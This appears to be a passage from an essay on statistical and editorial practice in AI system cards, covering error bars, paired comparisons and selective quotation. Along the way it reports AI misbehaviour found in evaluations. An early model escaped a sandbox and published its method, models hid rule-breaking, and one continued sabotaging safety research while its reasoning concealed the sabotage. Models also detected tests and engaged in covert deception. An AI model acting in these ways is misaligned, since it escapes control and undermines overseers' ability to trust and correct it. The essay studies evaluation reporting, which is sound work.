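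When the third model's scores disagree, readers can use the difference to correct other old scores only if the revision affected all the models equally. If the third model scored 97% in the old card and 96% in the new one, for example, a reader might subtract a point from every other old score. But the new violence requests would lower the score of a model that readily gives practical advice, and they might raise the score of one whose weakness was writing propaganda.

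Sometimes there is no previous card to consult. This was the case in the first weeks after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, when Fortune (2025) reported that Google appeared to have broken promises it made to governments. A customer who wanted a comparison then would have had to test both models, which is possible only while the older one is available. Kowal and colleagues have published the code for their persuasion test so that others can run it, but Google no longer offers some versions of Gemini 2.5.

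## Results without uncertainty estimates

Even with the right comparison row, readers need an estimate of how much scores vary by chance to tell whether two models really differ. A model rarely gets exactly the same score twice on the same test, because its answers vary from run to run. It might also have scored higher or lower on another set of equally good questions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply long-established statistical methods to AI tests, and much of the later advice builds on it. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, observed that developers tended to print the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead was statistically significant.

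### The standard error and the 95% interval

Suppose a model gives n responses and a share p of them are acceptable. The standard error (SE) estimates how far p would typically move if the developer repeated the test with new questions of the same kind:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% confidence interval for a measured rate p is p ± 1.96 × SE, where SE is the standard error, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. If a model responds harmlessly to 970 of 1,000 harmful requests, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points and the interval runs from 95.9% to 98.1%. Halving its width would take four times as many requests.

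To compare models A and B, a reader combines their standard errors and divides the gap by the result:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

z = (p_A − p_B) / SE of the difference

Here p_A and p_B are the two scores, and z is the gap between them measured in standard errors. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, statisticians usually call the difference significant. Two equally good models would show a gap that large less than one time in twenty.

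### Why pairing helps

The formula for the difference treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. Developers usually give both models the same questions, so they can compare the answers one question at a time. In this invented example, two models answer the same 500 questions:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 385 | 15 |
| Model A wrong | 30 | 70 |

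Model A answers 400 of 500 questions correctly (80%) and Model B answers 415 (83%). Treated as separate samples, the scores are 1.2 standard errors apart. But both models got the same 385 questions right and the same 70 wrong, so the gap comes entirely from the other 45, of which Model B answered 30 correctly and Model A 15. Comparing the models question by question reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.5 points to 1.3, which makes the three-point gap 2.2 standard errors.

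The general formula is:

SE of the paired difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

The correlation r, which ranges from −1 to +1, measures how far the two models succeed and fail on the same questions. It is 0.7 in the example. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, gives a typical range of 0.3 to 0.7 for frontier models on popular tests.

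Developers can compare models more precisely by having each model answer every question several times and averaging the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to variation in a model's answers. It finds that the second kind, which averaging reduces, is usually larger when models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the developer treats them as separate samples. The threshold falls to about 8 points if the developer compares the models question by question, and to 2 to 4 points if the developer also averages over repeated answers.

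Readers of a system card rarely have the question-by-question results needed for a paired comparison. For example, in one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 crashed 80.0% of about 830 software targets and Mythos Preview crashed 76.7%. The difference is 1.6 standard errors if the results are treated as independent samples, which isn't statistically significant, but it would be a significant 2.3 if the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5. Miller recommends that developers report the difference between two models, its standard error, and the correlation between their results.

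### Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on harmful requests

Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% (± 0.20%) of single harmful requests and Opus 4.8 to 97.46% (± 0.13%). Anthropic doesn't define the ± in the caption of this table or of the similar tables on pages 70 to 82 of the card, and the two likeliest meanings lead to different conclusions:

| If the margin is | SE, Mythos 5 | SE, Opus 4.8 | SE of the difference | Gap in standard errors |
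|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 95% interval | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 3.0 |
| one standard error | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 1.6 |

The margins are probably 95% intervals. In long conversations about self-harm, Fable 5 scored 96% (± 6%) on claude.ai. If each conversation either passes or fails, a score that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 conversations. The standard error would then be at most about 4 points, so the 6-point margin is too large to be a standard error. If the margins in that table are 95% intervals, they are close to what 50 conversations would give for each Mythos and Fable model, and 100 for each Opus and Sonnet model. The doubling makes sense because Anthropic tested the Opus and Sonnet models both with and without extended reasoning.

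On this reading, the gap of 0.37 points is about three standard errors, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.61 points. Equally good models would show a gap this large about once in 400 comparisons. If both models got the same requests and their results were correlated at 0.3 to 0.7, the gap would be 3.6 to 5.1 standard errors.

Anthropic's requests are in seven languages, which could weaken the result. Miller examined a mathematics test with the same questions in many languages. A model that fails a question in French will often fail it in Korean, so seven translations provide less information than seven separate questions. Allowing for this nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Anthropic doesn't state in its results section whether its requests are translations of one another or whether the margins allow for it. If they are translations and the margins ignore this, an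 adjustment as large as Miller's would reduce the gap to 1.6 standard errors before any gain from pairing.

The small decline is therefore probably real, although the two models' reasoning settings differed.

### Three successes in ten

Chance affects results far more in tests with few attempts. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over simulated computer networks, and Mythos 5 succeeded on one of them in 6 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview did equally well, but if it had succeeded in only 3, a headline could have truthfully said that the success rate had doubled.

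The usual formula works badly for such small numbers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that it generally produces intervals that are too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For yes-or-no results they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

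In this formula, z is fixed at 1.96, and p and n mean the same as before. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no tests with 15 to 100 items.

The Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and from 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. These intervals overlap widely, but overlap alone doesn't prove that a difference is due to chance, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, shows that if the models were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap of at least three would occur 37% of the time. The institute would need about 40 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%.

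The card's results on a simulated industrial control system need the same caution. Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 never did. If Mythos 5 also had ten attempts, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five even if the models were equally capable. The institute sensibly draws "no strong conclusion" about Mythos 5's ability to attack such systems.

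The usual formula for margins of error also fails near 0% and 100%, and the Fable 5 card shows signs of this. Mythos Preview refused 0.02% (± 0.04%) of benign requests about self-harm, so the interval includes refusal rates below zero. Fable 5's perfect scores on child safety have no margin, because the formula gives a standard error of zero when a model never fails. Even after 300 requests without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%.

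### Gains as progress and losses as noise

If a developer ran 20 tests on a new model that was exactly as good as the old one, chance would raise about ten scores and lower about ten. If the developer then announced the gains as progress and attributed the losses to noise, the new model would appear better on about ten tests and worse on none. An uncertainty interval next to every change would show readers that most of the gains were no more reliable than the losses.

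In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI calls its two improvements on disallowed content statistically significant and says minor regressions on erotic content in its image tests "had low statistical significance". Both statements may be correct, but the text gives no interval or test result for either, so readers can't check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to gains and losses.

Developers can also examine losses more closely than gains. Google DeepMind reviewed the losses in the Gemini 3.8 Flash card by hand and mostly found false alarms or responses that were "not egregious", but the card mentions no review of gains. Google explains that its automated results vary and that it reviews flagged responses for dangerous material. Although this is a good way to find a reason to delay a release, it is a poor way to compare two models, because reviewers who read only flagged responses can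 find false alarms but not harmful responses that the automated grader missed.

A high rate of false alarms doesn't by itself explain an increase in flagged responses. Google doesn't publish the rates behind the 5.4-point rise in the multilingual test, but the grader might, for example, have flagged 20 of every 1,000 responses from the old model and 74 from the new one. If 80% of the flags were wrong for both models, 4 responses from the old model would still be unsafe and about 15 from the new one. The increase in percentage points would be much smaller, but the new model would still be almost four times as likely to give an unsafe response. The increase would disappear only if a larger share of the new model's flags were wrong, and reviewers would have to read flagged responses from both models to find out. They should also read some unflagged responses, preferably without knowing which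 model wrote them. A response judged "not egregious" may still break Google's rules, because the label describes only its severity.

OpenAI blamed flawed tests for much of the decline in how well a monitor could read GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning. It read samples by hand from the two groups of tests with substantial regressions, but it doesn't mention a similar check of the tests with impossible tasks, where the result improved. OpenAI describes what its reviewers found and admits it can't fully rule out another explanation for one of the declines.

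By contrast, Anthropic describes two results in the Fable 5 card in ways that don't favor its model. In long conversations about child safety, Mythos 5 scored 89% compared with 85% for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says the improvement was "within the margin of error". In long conversations about self-harm, the score fell from 70% to 54%, which Anthropic calls a regression. The fall is only 1.6 standard errors, with a 95% interval from a drop of 35 points to a gain of 3. Anthropic could truthfully have reported no statistically significant change, but it had good reason not to, because its policy experts' reading of the transcripts also indicated a regression. The 54% score is also significantly worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6's 74%, by 2.4 standard errors.

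The absence of a significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equally safe, especially in a small test. A developer that wants to claim a model is "on par" with its predecessor can use an equivalence test. The developer decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the data rule out a difference of that size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines such tests with a comparison of two samples from the same model. Any difference between those samples must be noise, so readers can compare it with the differences between models.

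### Which cards give intervals

Three cards from 2026 show how much the developers' practices differ:

| Card | Intervals | Results without intervals in the text | Can readers calculate their own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A ± for harmful and benign requests, child safety, self-harm and disordered eating | Cyberattack tests | Often, because Anthropic gives the number of tasks or attempts in several cyberattack tests |
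| GPT-5.4 Thinking | None in the text, though OpenAI calls some changes significant or not | Health tests and simulated cyberattacks | For the simulated cyberattacks, because OpenAI lists every scenario |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | None | All five automated safety and tone tests | No, because Google gives neither the scores nor the number of prompts |

Knowing the number of attempts is often enough to judge a result. In the Firefox test, for example, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%) and Mythos Preview in 70.8%. The 250 trials were five attempts at each of 50 kinds of crash, so they were not fully independent. But even if all five attempts at each kind of crash had the same outcome, the gap would be 2.2 standard errors, so the improvement is probably real.

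The GPT-5.4 Thinking card reports a success rate of 73.33% in simulated cyberattacks, compared with 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The test has only 15 scenarios, so the models differ by one scenario, and the two decimal places overstate the result's precision. The 95% Wilson interval for GPT-5.4 Thinking runs from 48% to 89%.

Ambiguous margins like those in the Fable 5 card are common. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* finds that the error bars in AI companies' charts usually show one standard error in each direction and often have no clear label. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, but people tend to assume it almost certainly does. Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide, and found only the research group METR using them.

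Labeling an interval "95%" doesn't specify what it describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second is harder to estimate, so its interval is wider. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the first measure but not the second. A customer nearly always needs the second, because users won't ask the exact questions in the test.

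Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. One item on the checklist is a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. All three reports included a version of the same virology test, but only Google's gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Google's report left out the human expert scores that the other two included, so readers couldn't compare the model's result with an expert's. Because Google published intervals in that report, their absence from the Gemini 3.8 Flash card does not reflect a fixed company policy.

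### What intervals leave out

A confidence interval doesn't show whether a test is too easy or its grader makes mistakes. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which a model chooses a single correct answer, and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor, o1. When the test's creators later used a harder version, in which a model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues point out that scores on the easier version may have reached their limit. A narrow interval around each 59% would only have made readers more confident that the models were equally capable.

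Many safety tests rely on an AI judge, whose verdicts can depend on the model chosen as judge and the wording of its instructions. The usual standard error leaves out this variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that the usual standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than a corrected one in tests on safety and ideology. Adding questions makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around a score that may be wrong. When two models are compared, some of the judge's errors affect both equally and cancel out, but errors that favour one model's style of answer remain.

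An interval also applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves there as it did in the test. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for OpenAI, reported covert deception in about 1% of cases when nothing in the prompt encouraged it. It also found more signs than in earlier models that the model recognised it was being tested (21.3%). If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its rate of deception in ordinary use could be well above even a carefully calculated interval.

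An ordinary 95% interval applies to one comparison, while a card may contain hundreds, so a few will look significant by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public ranking of nine models, which implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction for that number, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. The gap of three standard errors between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is easily significant as a single comparison, but it would also fail the simplest such correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by 36.

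## Why alarming findings are also quoted selectively

Critics and reporters can quote a system card as selectively as its developer can. An article that leaves out the conditions of a test can make a model look more dangerous than the evidence supports, just as a launch post that leaves out a decline makes it look safer.

### The best-aligned and riskiest model

The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview contains two conclusions that seem to contradict each other. On page 54, Anthropic calls the model the best-aligned it has released "by a significant margin" on nearly every measure. Two sentences later, it says the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it has released.

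Anthropic compares a more capable model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs. Users likewise give a more capable model harder tasks and check its work less, and it can do more damage when it goes wrong. If an older model does something reckless in 10 of 10,000 tasks, and a newer one does so in only 4 of every 10,000 but is given 50,000 tasks, the number of reckless actions doubles from 10 to 20.

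Either conclusion can mislead when quoted alone. A company that hears only "best-aligned" might relax its supervision, which is one of the ways Anthropic expects the risk to arise. Someone who hears only "greatest risk" might think the model behaves worse than its predecessors, but Anthropic attributes the risk to the model's abilities and new uses.

Anthropic has repeated its claim that Mythos Preview is its best-aligned model both with and without a warning. In a separate risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic put "best-aligned" first among its core findings but immediately added that the model sometimes takes concerning actions to get around obstacles. The later card for Claude Opus 4.8 refers to "our best-aligned model, Mythos Preview" when comparing the two models' alignment results. That is reasonable in a comparison of scores, but a reader who knew Mythos Preview only from that phrase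 would not know that Anthropic also considered it the riskiest.

Three news outlets opened with other subjects. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* covered British government tests of the model's hacking skills. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) took its headline from a psychiatrist's assessment of the model, which fills about three of the card's 244 pages. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) called Fable 5 "safer" and said Anthropic had once thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for "this model", but Anthropic had made that judgement about Mythos Preview, an earlier model.

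Neither alignment conclusion appears in these headlines or opening paragraphs, or in the card's abstract. The abstract covers the leap in capabilities and the decision not to release the model widely, so a reporter in a hurry would naturally start with those.

Commentators varied more in which findings they reported. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* has a section headed "Mundane Alignment Is Excellent", which describes the model as highly aligned for practical purposes. *Overview*, an online guide to the card, gives both conclusions under the heading "The Central Paradox". An update from the law firm CMS, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, opens with Anthropic's warning that keeping catastrophic risks low "could be a major challenge". In the card, that warning directly follows the sentence "Current risks remain low." CMS's wording implies this, but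 a client skimming the update could easily miss it.

The clearest example of selective quotation is the subtitle of *Inside Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), an analysis on a personal website. It describes a model that "covers its tracks, and worries its own creators". Anthropic says that earlier versions of the model tried to hide rule-breaking in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, and that it found no clear case in the final version. Most readers of the subtitle would change their opinion of the model if they knew this.

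### How a sevenfold increase lost its context

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether a pre-release version of Mythos 5 would sabotage safety research it was supposed to help with. The model acted as a research agent in a setting that resembled work inside an AI company. Some tests were unprompted, meaning that nothing pushed the model towards sabotage. Others were prefilled, meaning that the model started partway through a transcript in which it already seemed to be sabotaging the research.

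Mythos 5 did not sabotage the research in any unprompted test. Anthropic prints the institute's other results on pages 129 to 131 of the Fable 5 card, including these:

| | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly refused to help with safety research | 7.2% | 14.6% | 15.5% | 18.1% |
| Continued the sabotage in prefilled tests | 14% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Reasoning did not match output when it continued the sabotage | 69% | 68% | 0% | 15% |
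| Told real transcripts from imitations when asked to | 84% | 72% | 78% | 60% |

Simula's news article gives a sevenfold figure without mentioning the test conditions. The figure almost certainly comes from the second row, because 14% is seven times 2% and nothing else in the institute's statement gives a similar ratio. It therefore applies only to the comparison with Mythos Preview in prefilled tests. Compared with the two Opus models, the increase was fourteenfold.

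Even "about seven" is rough. The institute rounded its percentages, so the measured ratio could be anything from about five to almost ten. The card doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate how much chance might have contributed.

The article also defines compromising safety research as working against attempts to test the model's own behaviour, but the institute was studying whether a model undermines research it has been asked to carry out. A reader could conclude that Mythos 5 often resists being tested, which these results don't show.

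How much the missing condition matters depends on how often a model ends up partway through sabotage in real use. Suppose that in every million research sessions, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview each sabotage the work on their own initiative 10 times, and each end up partway through sabotage for some other reason, such as a misunderstood instruction, in another 100 sessions. Mythos 5 would continue in 14 of those 100 sessions and Mythos Preview in 2. Mythos 5 would then sabotage research 24 times in total and Mythos Preview 12 times, making Mythos 5 twice as likely to do so overall. These frequencies are invented, and the real ones may be very different.

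The institute nonetheless calls the increase in the prefilled result "noteworthy" because a model could slip into misbehaviour in real use, for example if small transgressions grow into larger ones. It also suspects that one misbehaving copy of a model could draw others in by giving them a transcript to continue. When Mythos 5 continued the sabotage in transcripts that included reasoning, its reasoning usually didn't match its output, which the institute counts as covert behaviour. Simula's article omits this mismatch, which is arguably as worrying as the sevenfold increase.

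The clean result in the unprompted tests is not conclusive either. All the models could tell the institute's tests from real use when asked, and if they suspect a test, they may be able to act on that suspicion without mentioning it. The institute also tested a limited range of scenarios. Quoting only that Mythos 5 "does not compromise safety research" would be as selective as Simula's quotation.

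Anthropic's summaries of the finding, by contrast, leave out the sevenfold increase. In the alignment chapter's key findings, Anthropic cites the institute's prefilled tests without figures and adds that it does not find the behaviour "fully novel or actively dangerous". Yet in the Mythos Preview card's key findings, Anthropic had given the ratio for a smaller increase in a similar outside test, in which that model was "more than twice as likely as prior models" to continue sabotaging its safeguards.

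The executive summary of the Fable 5 card mentions neither the 14% nor the absence of sabotage in unprompted tests. In the launch post, Anthropic mentions the institute only when discussing attempts to break the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Someone who read the launch post and then Simula's article would first see the sevenfold figure without the condition that explains it, and would have to read the card itself to find that condition.

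### Vivid episodes and small regressions

The cases so far suggest that vivid episodes spread more easily than small numerical regressions. The Mythos Preview card, for example, describes how an earlier version of the model broke out of an isolated test computer when a simulated user told it to, then posted details of its method online without being asked. People can understand and retell that story without knowing how any other model performed, but to understand why a rise from 2% to 14% matters, they need to know what a prefilled test is and which model had the 2% rate.

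The evidence for this pattern is thin. Computing opened with the model completing a simulated 32-step attack, Ars Technica with the psychiatrist, and the personal website with hidden rule-breaking. None of the pieces on Mythos Preview described above led with a small change in a safety score. But this is a small, non-random sample of headlines and opening paragraphs, and the articles may discuss scores further down.

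There are also counterexamples. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, a commenter in a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's card quoted its sentence about regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Simula's article mentions the same decline. Neither gives a figure, so regressions can evidently spread when described only in words. A number can spread too if it is dramatic enough, as the sevenfold figure did.

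Alarming findings may be quoted as much for their placement as for their vividness. Anthropic put the sandbox episode and several similar ones at the start of the alignment chapter in the Mythos Preview card, under a heading that describes them as a "highlight". The self-harm sentence that the Hacker News commenter quoted comes from the Fable 5 card's executive summary. Most of the regressions that nobody seems to quote are deep inside the same card. Mythos Preview had also improved on most alignment measures, so critics of its card had fewer regressions to quote.

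A better test would compare cards that put an episode deep in the text and a regression on the first page with cards that do the reverse. Researchers could count which findings reached the news, much as Yavchitz and colleagues did with medical trials. Until someone does this, the claim that episodes spread more easily is a plausible guess.

Quoting an episode can be fair, because it can reveal a problem that average scores miss. Anthropic admits that it didn't know how risky early versions of Mythos Preview were when its staff began using them. The reckless actions occurred in long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to imitate in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. Every version Anthropic used had scored as less risky than recent models in tests of the model's own tendencies, but the company eventually observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all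 involving earlier versions.

Anthropic also raised its alignment risk rating in August because of incidents. In July, AISI had declared a security incident after AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations acted against real people and organisations. Such incidents can harm people even when the average rate of misbehaviour is low.

Quoting an episode is misleading if it implies that the episode is typical or current. In the sandbox case, readers need to know that the model was an earlier version and was instructed to escape. They also need to know that it published the details on its own initiative, or they might dismiss the whole episode as obedience.

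### Does criticism punish openness?

Critics can quote only what a developer or an outside tester publishes. Simula could cite the institute's result because Anthropic gave the institute early access to Mythos 5 and printed its criticism. A developer that refused such access would not have to explain a result like the sevenfold figure. The Hacker News commenter was amazed that someone would accept the decline on self-harm "[a]nd then decide to write it down." If Anthropic concluded that disclosing the decline was the mistake, its next card would be less informative.

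The incentive can be put as a simple inequality. A developer that cared only about its reputation would publish a bad result if:

D < q × H

Publishing an alarming result is better for a developer than withholding it only if D < qH, where D is the damage from publishing, q is the chance that outsiders will discover the result anyway, and H is the damage if they do. If D is 2 and H is 10, q has to be above 20%. If critics quote the result without its context and this doubles D, q has to be above 40%. Criticism of the most open developer could therefore lead it, and any competitor that is watching, to publish less.

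The reply is that disclosure exists to allow outside scrutiny. Customers gain little from a long list of weaknesses if nobody may hold the developer to account for them. Scrutiny can also change the other side of the inequality, because independent tests raise q and criticism of developers that conceal results raises H. A critic who objects to Mythos 5's 14% can also ask Google why it called Gemini 3 Pro's rate of harmful responses "low" without publishing the rate.

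One case from the Fable 5 card supports this reply. The card's original version disclosed a safeguard that reduced the model's performance without telling users, and critics objected that users would no longer know whether to trust a poor answer. Anthropic replaced the safeguard within two days. It doesn't explain why in its changelog, but the timing suggests that the criticism contributed to the change. Critics would have had much less to object to without the disclosure.

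The penalty probably also depends on the kind of bad news. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Fable*, a hostile blog post, compares Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release with showman P.T. Barnum's way of drawing crowds. Outsiders can't verify that Anthropic was seeking publicity, but a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking advertises its abilities. Admitting that a model handles conversations about self-harm worse than an older one has no such benefit. If criticism discourages disclosure, it is more likely to discourage admissions like this.

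There is little evidence so far that Anthropic has become less open. Two months after the Mythos Preview card, it published a longer one that included the institute's criticism. However, Simula reports that Anthropic has stopped disclosing certain details about test questions in its training data. The article gives no reason, so the change may be unrelated to criticism.

The value of scrutiny also does not excuse leaving out the conditions of a test. Simula could have written that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as Mythos Preview "to continue sabotage already under way". The criticism would then have been accurate and only slightly longer, and Anthropic would still have had to answer it.

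## Reporting rules in AI, medicine and finance

Simula was free to omit the test conditions behind its sevenfold figure, and Anthropic to omit the browsing result from its summary. Two kinds of rule could limit that freedom. A disclosure rule requires certain information to appear somewhere in a document. A presentation rule governs where the information appears, how prominent it is and what is next to it.

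Most of the Fable 5 card's faults are in presentation. Anthropic disclosed on page 145 that Mythos 5 invented missing material in about 18% of cases, so a disclosure rule would have changed nothing there. Under a presentation rule, the figure might have appeared in the executive summary. A disclosure rule would help more with comparison rows and confidence intervals, which some cards omit entirely.

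### Standards for AI reports

Researchers have proposed several standards for AI reports since 2025, and developers are free to ignore all of them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the checklist for tests of chemical and biological risk, is probably the most detailed. It lists 28 criteria in six groups, from the threat a test is meant to measure to the conclusions the developer draws from it. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for the complete version. For example, the developer must at least state how many questions the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original and an explanation of how the questions were chosen. Without that explanation, a developer could make a model look less dangerous by keeping only the hardest questions.

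McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM gives no credit for information that appears only in another document. If it covered every test in the Fable 5 card, Anthropic would lose points wherever the card refers readers to an older card for an explanation. Developers may withhold hazardous details as long as they share them with an independent body that vouches for them in the report. To get full marks, a developer must also describe notable disagreements about what the results mean and state how long it allowed for interpreting them before release.

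None of the criteria concerns the order or prominence of results. A developer could meet all of them on page 300, whatever it wrote in the executive summary. The checklist also covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 applied to any one test.

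| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Selection from LAB-Bench (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology, and a proxy for weapons knowledge (its best results) | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one of the three reports, and 8 of those were met in full. No report met the other 7, which included giving a sample question and stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Developers could therefore improve their reports a good deal by adopting one another's practices.

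The missing information can change how a result looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On the virology test the experts had answered a harder version, so that comparison favours the model.)

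All three reports came out before STREAM, so their scores are a baseline and don't show whether the checklist has had any effect. Someone would have to score the 2026 system cards the same way to find out.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) want reports to describe the circumstances of a test: who the testers were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. A statement that outside experts examined a model means little if they had two days and no access to the version without safeguards. Staufer, Yang and colleagues also warn that selective reporting can make even a rigorous evaluation misleading.

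They scored 20 reports published between 2023 and 2025 from 0 to 2 on each of these points and on whether the report gave its justifications, assumptions and limitations. The average was 0.86, with 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how testers were chosen and paid. Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so practice varied about as much within one company as between companies. The proposal calls for an executive summary for non-technical readers, but its main features don't specify which results it should include.

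*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a presentation rule. Its software collects published scores and displays them on a website, so it doesn't depend on developers filling in another form. Each score is classified under up to five levels, from a family of tests down to the exact measure. For example, the 0.994 that GPT-5 is said to have scored on the mathematics test MATH is its accuracy on one subset of one version of the test, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. This addresses the problem of averages, as long as somebody has published the scores that make them up.

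The site also flags missing settings, thin documentation, scores that only the developer has reported, and scores that differ between sources. Policymakers see these warnings in plain language, and researchers can switch to the technical details. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the project, accepts error reports from readers and keeps a version history of its corrections.

Ghosh and colleagues applied the system to more than 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Of 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 had scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold.

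The threshold is the same for every test and ignores sampling error, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, so chance alone would often trigger the warning in small tests. The larger limitation for system cards is that many safety tests are the developer's own. Nobody else has published Mythos 5's results on Anthropic's long conversations about self-harm, so the software would have nothing to compare them with. People interviewed during the design liked the cards, and one said the cards saved a lot of time, but the planned study of how well readers understand them has not yet been done.

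The *AI Transparency Atlas* addresses scattered and missing information by scoring how fully developers document their models. Its software searches public sources, and three language models vote on whether each topic is covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. Safety evaluation makes up 25% of the score and critical risks 20%. Scoring 50 models cost less than three dollars. Together, the models lost 148 of the 200 points available for coverage of deception, which is worth four points per model. Leading developers such as Anthropic and xAI scored about 80% overall.

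Because the software gathers evidence from anywhere online, a developer doesn't lower its Atlas score by spreading its results over a card, two addenda and a blog post, though STREAM would penalise it for doing so. The Atlas score also doesn't depend on whether results are good or bad, so a detailed account of a regression earns the same credit as one of an improvement. That is sensible for a measure of openness, but a buyer could mistake a score of 80% for a safety rating.

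The team also looked at 100 model cards on the sharing platform Hugging Face and documents for five leading models. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. They recommend that developers also publish their documentation in a standard machine-readable format. If that format included test scores for older models, a short program could list every regression in the Fable 5 card, however Anthropic had described it.

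### What a medical abstract must contain

Medicine has a checklist for abstracts, the part of a paper that most people read. It belongs to CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines drawn up by researchers and journal editors. *CONSORT for reporting randomised trials in journal and conference abstracts* (2008), by Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues, lists 17 items that the abstract of a clinical trial should contain. For the main outcome, the abstract should give the result in each group, the size of the effect and its precision, usually as a confidence interval. It should also name important side effects.

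This would rule out a summary made up entirely of phrases like "broadly comparable". It is a disclosure rule, but it works like a presentation rule because it applies to the abstract alone, so reporting side effects only in the body of the paper isn't enough. The required items fit into 250 to 300 words, so lack of space doesn't justify omitting them. Anthropic used about 900 words for the executive summary of the Fable 5 card, although it had far more tests to cover than a single trial has outcomes.

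The checklist binds authors only if a journal enforces it, and enforcement seems to improve reporting. Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues counted how many of nine frequently neglected items appeared in each of 955 abstracts published in five leading journals between 2006 and 2009 (*Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts in high impact medical journals*, 2012). At the two journals whose editors enforced the checklist, the average rose immediately by 1.5 items. After 23 months it was 5.41 out of nine, about 53% higher than projected from the earlier trend. The other three journals showed no such improvement, including one that recommended the checklist to authors without enforcing it.

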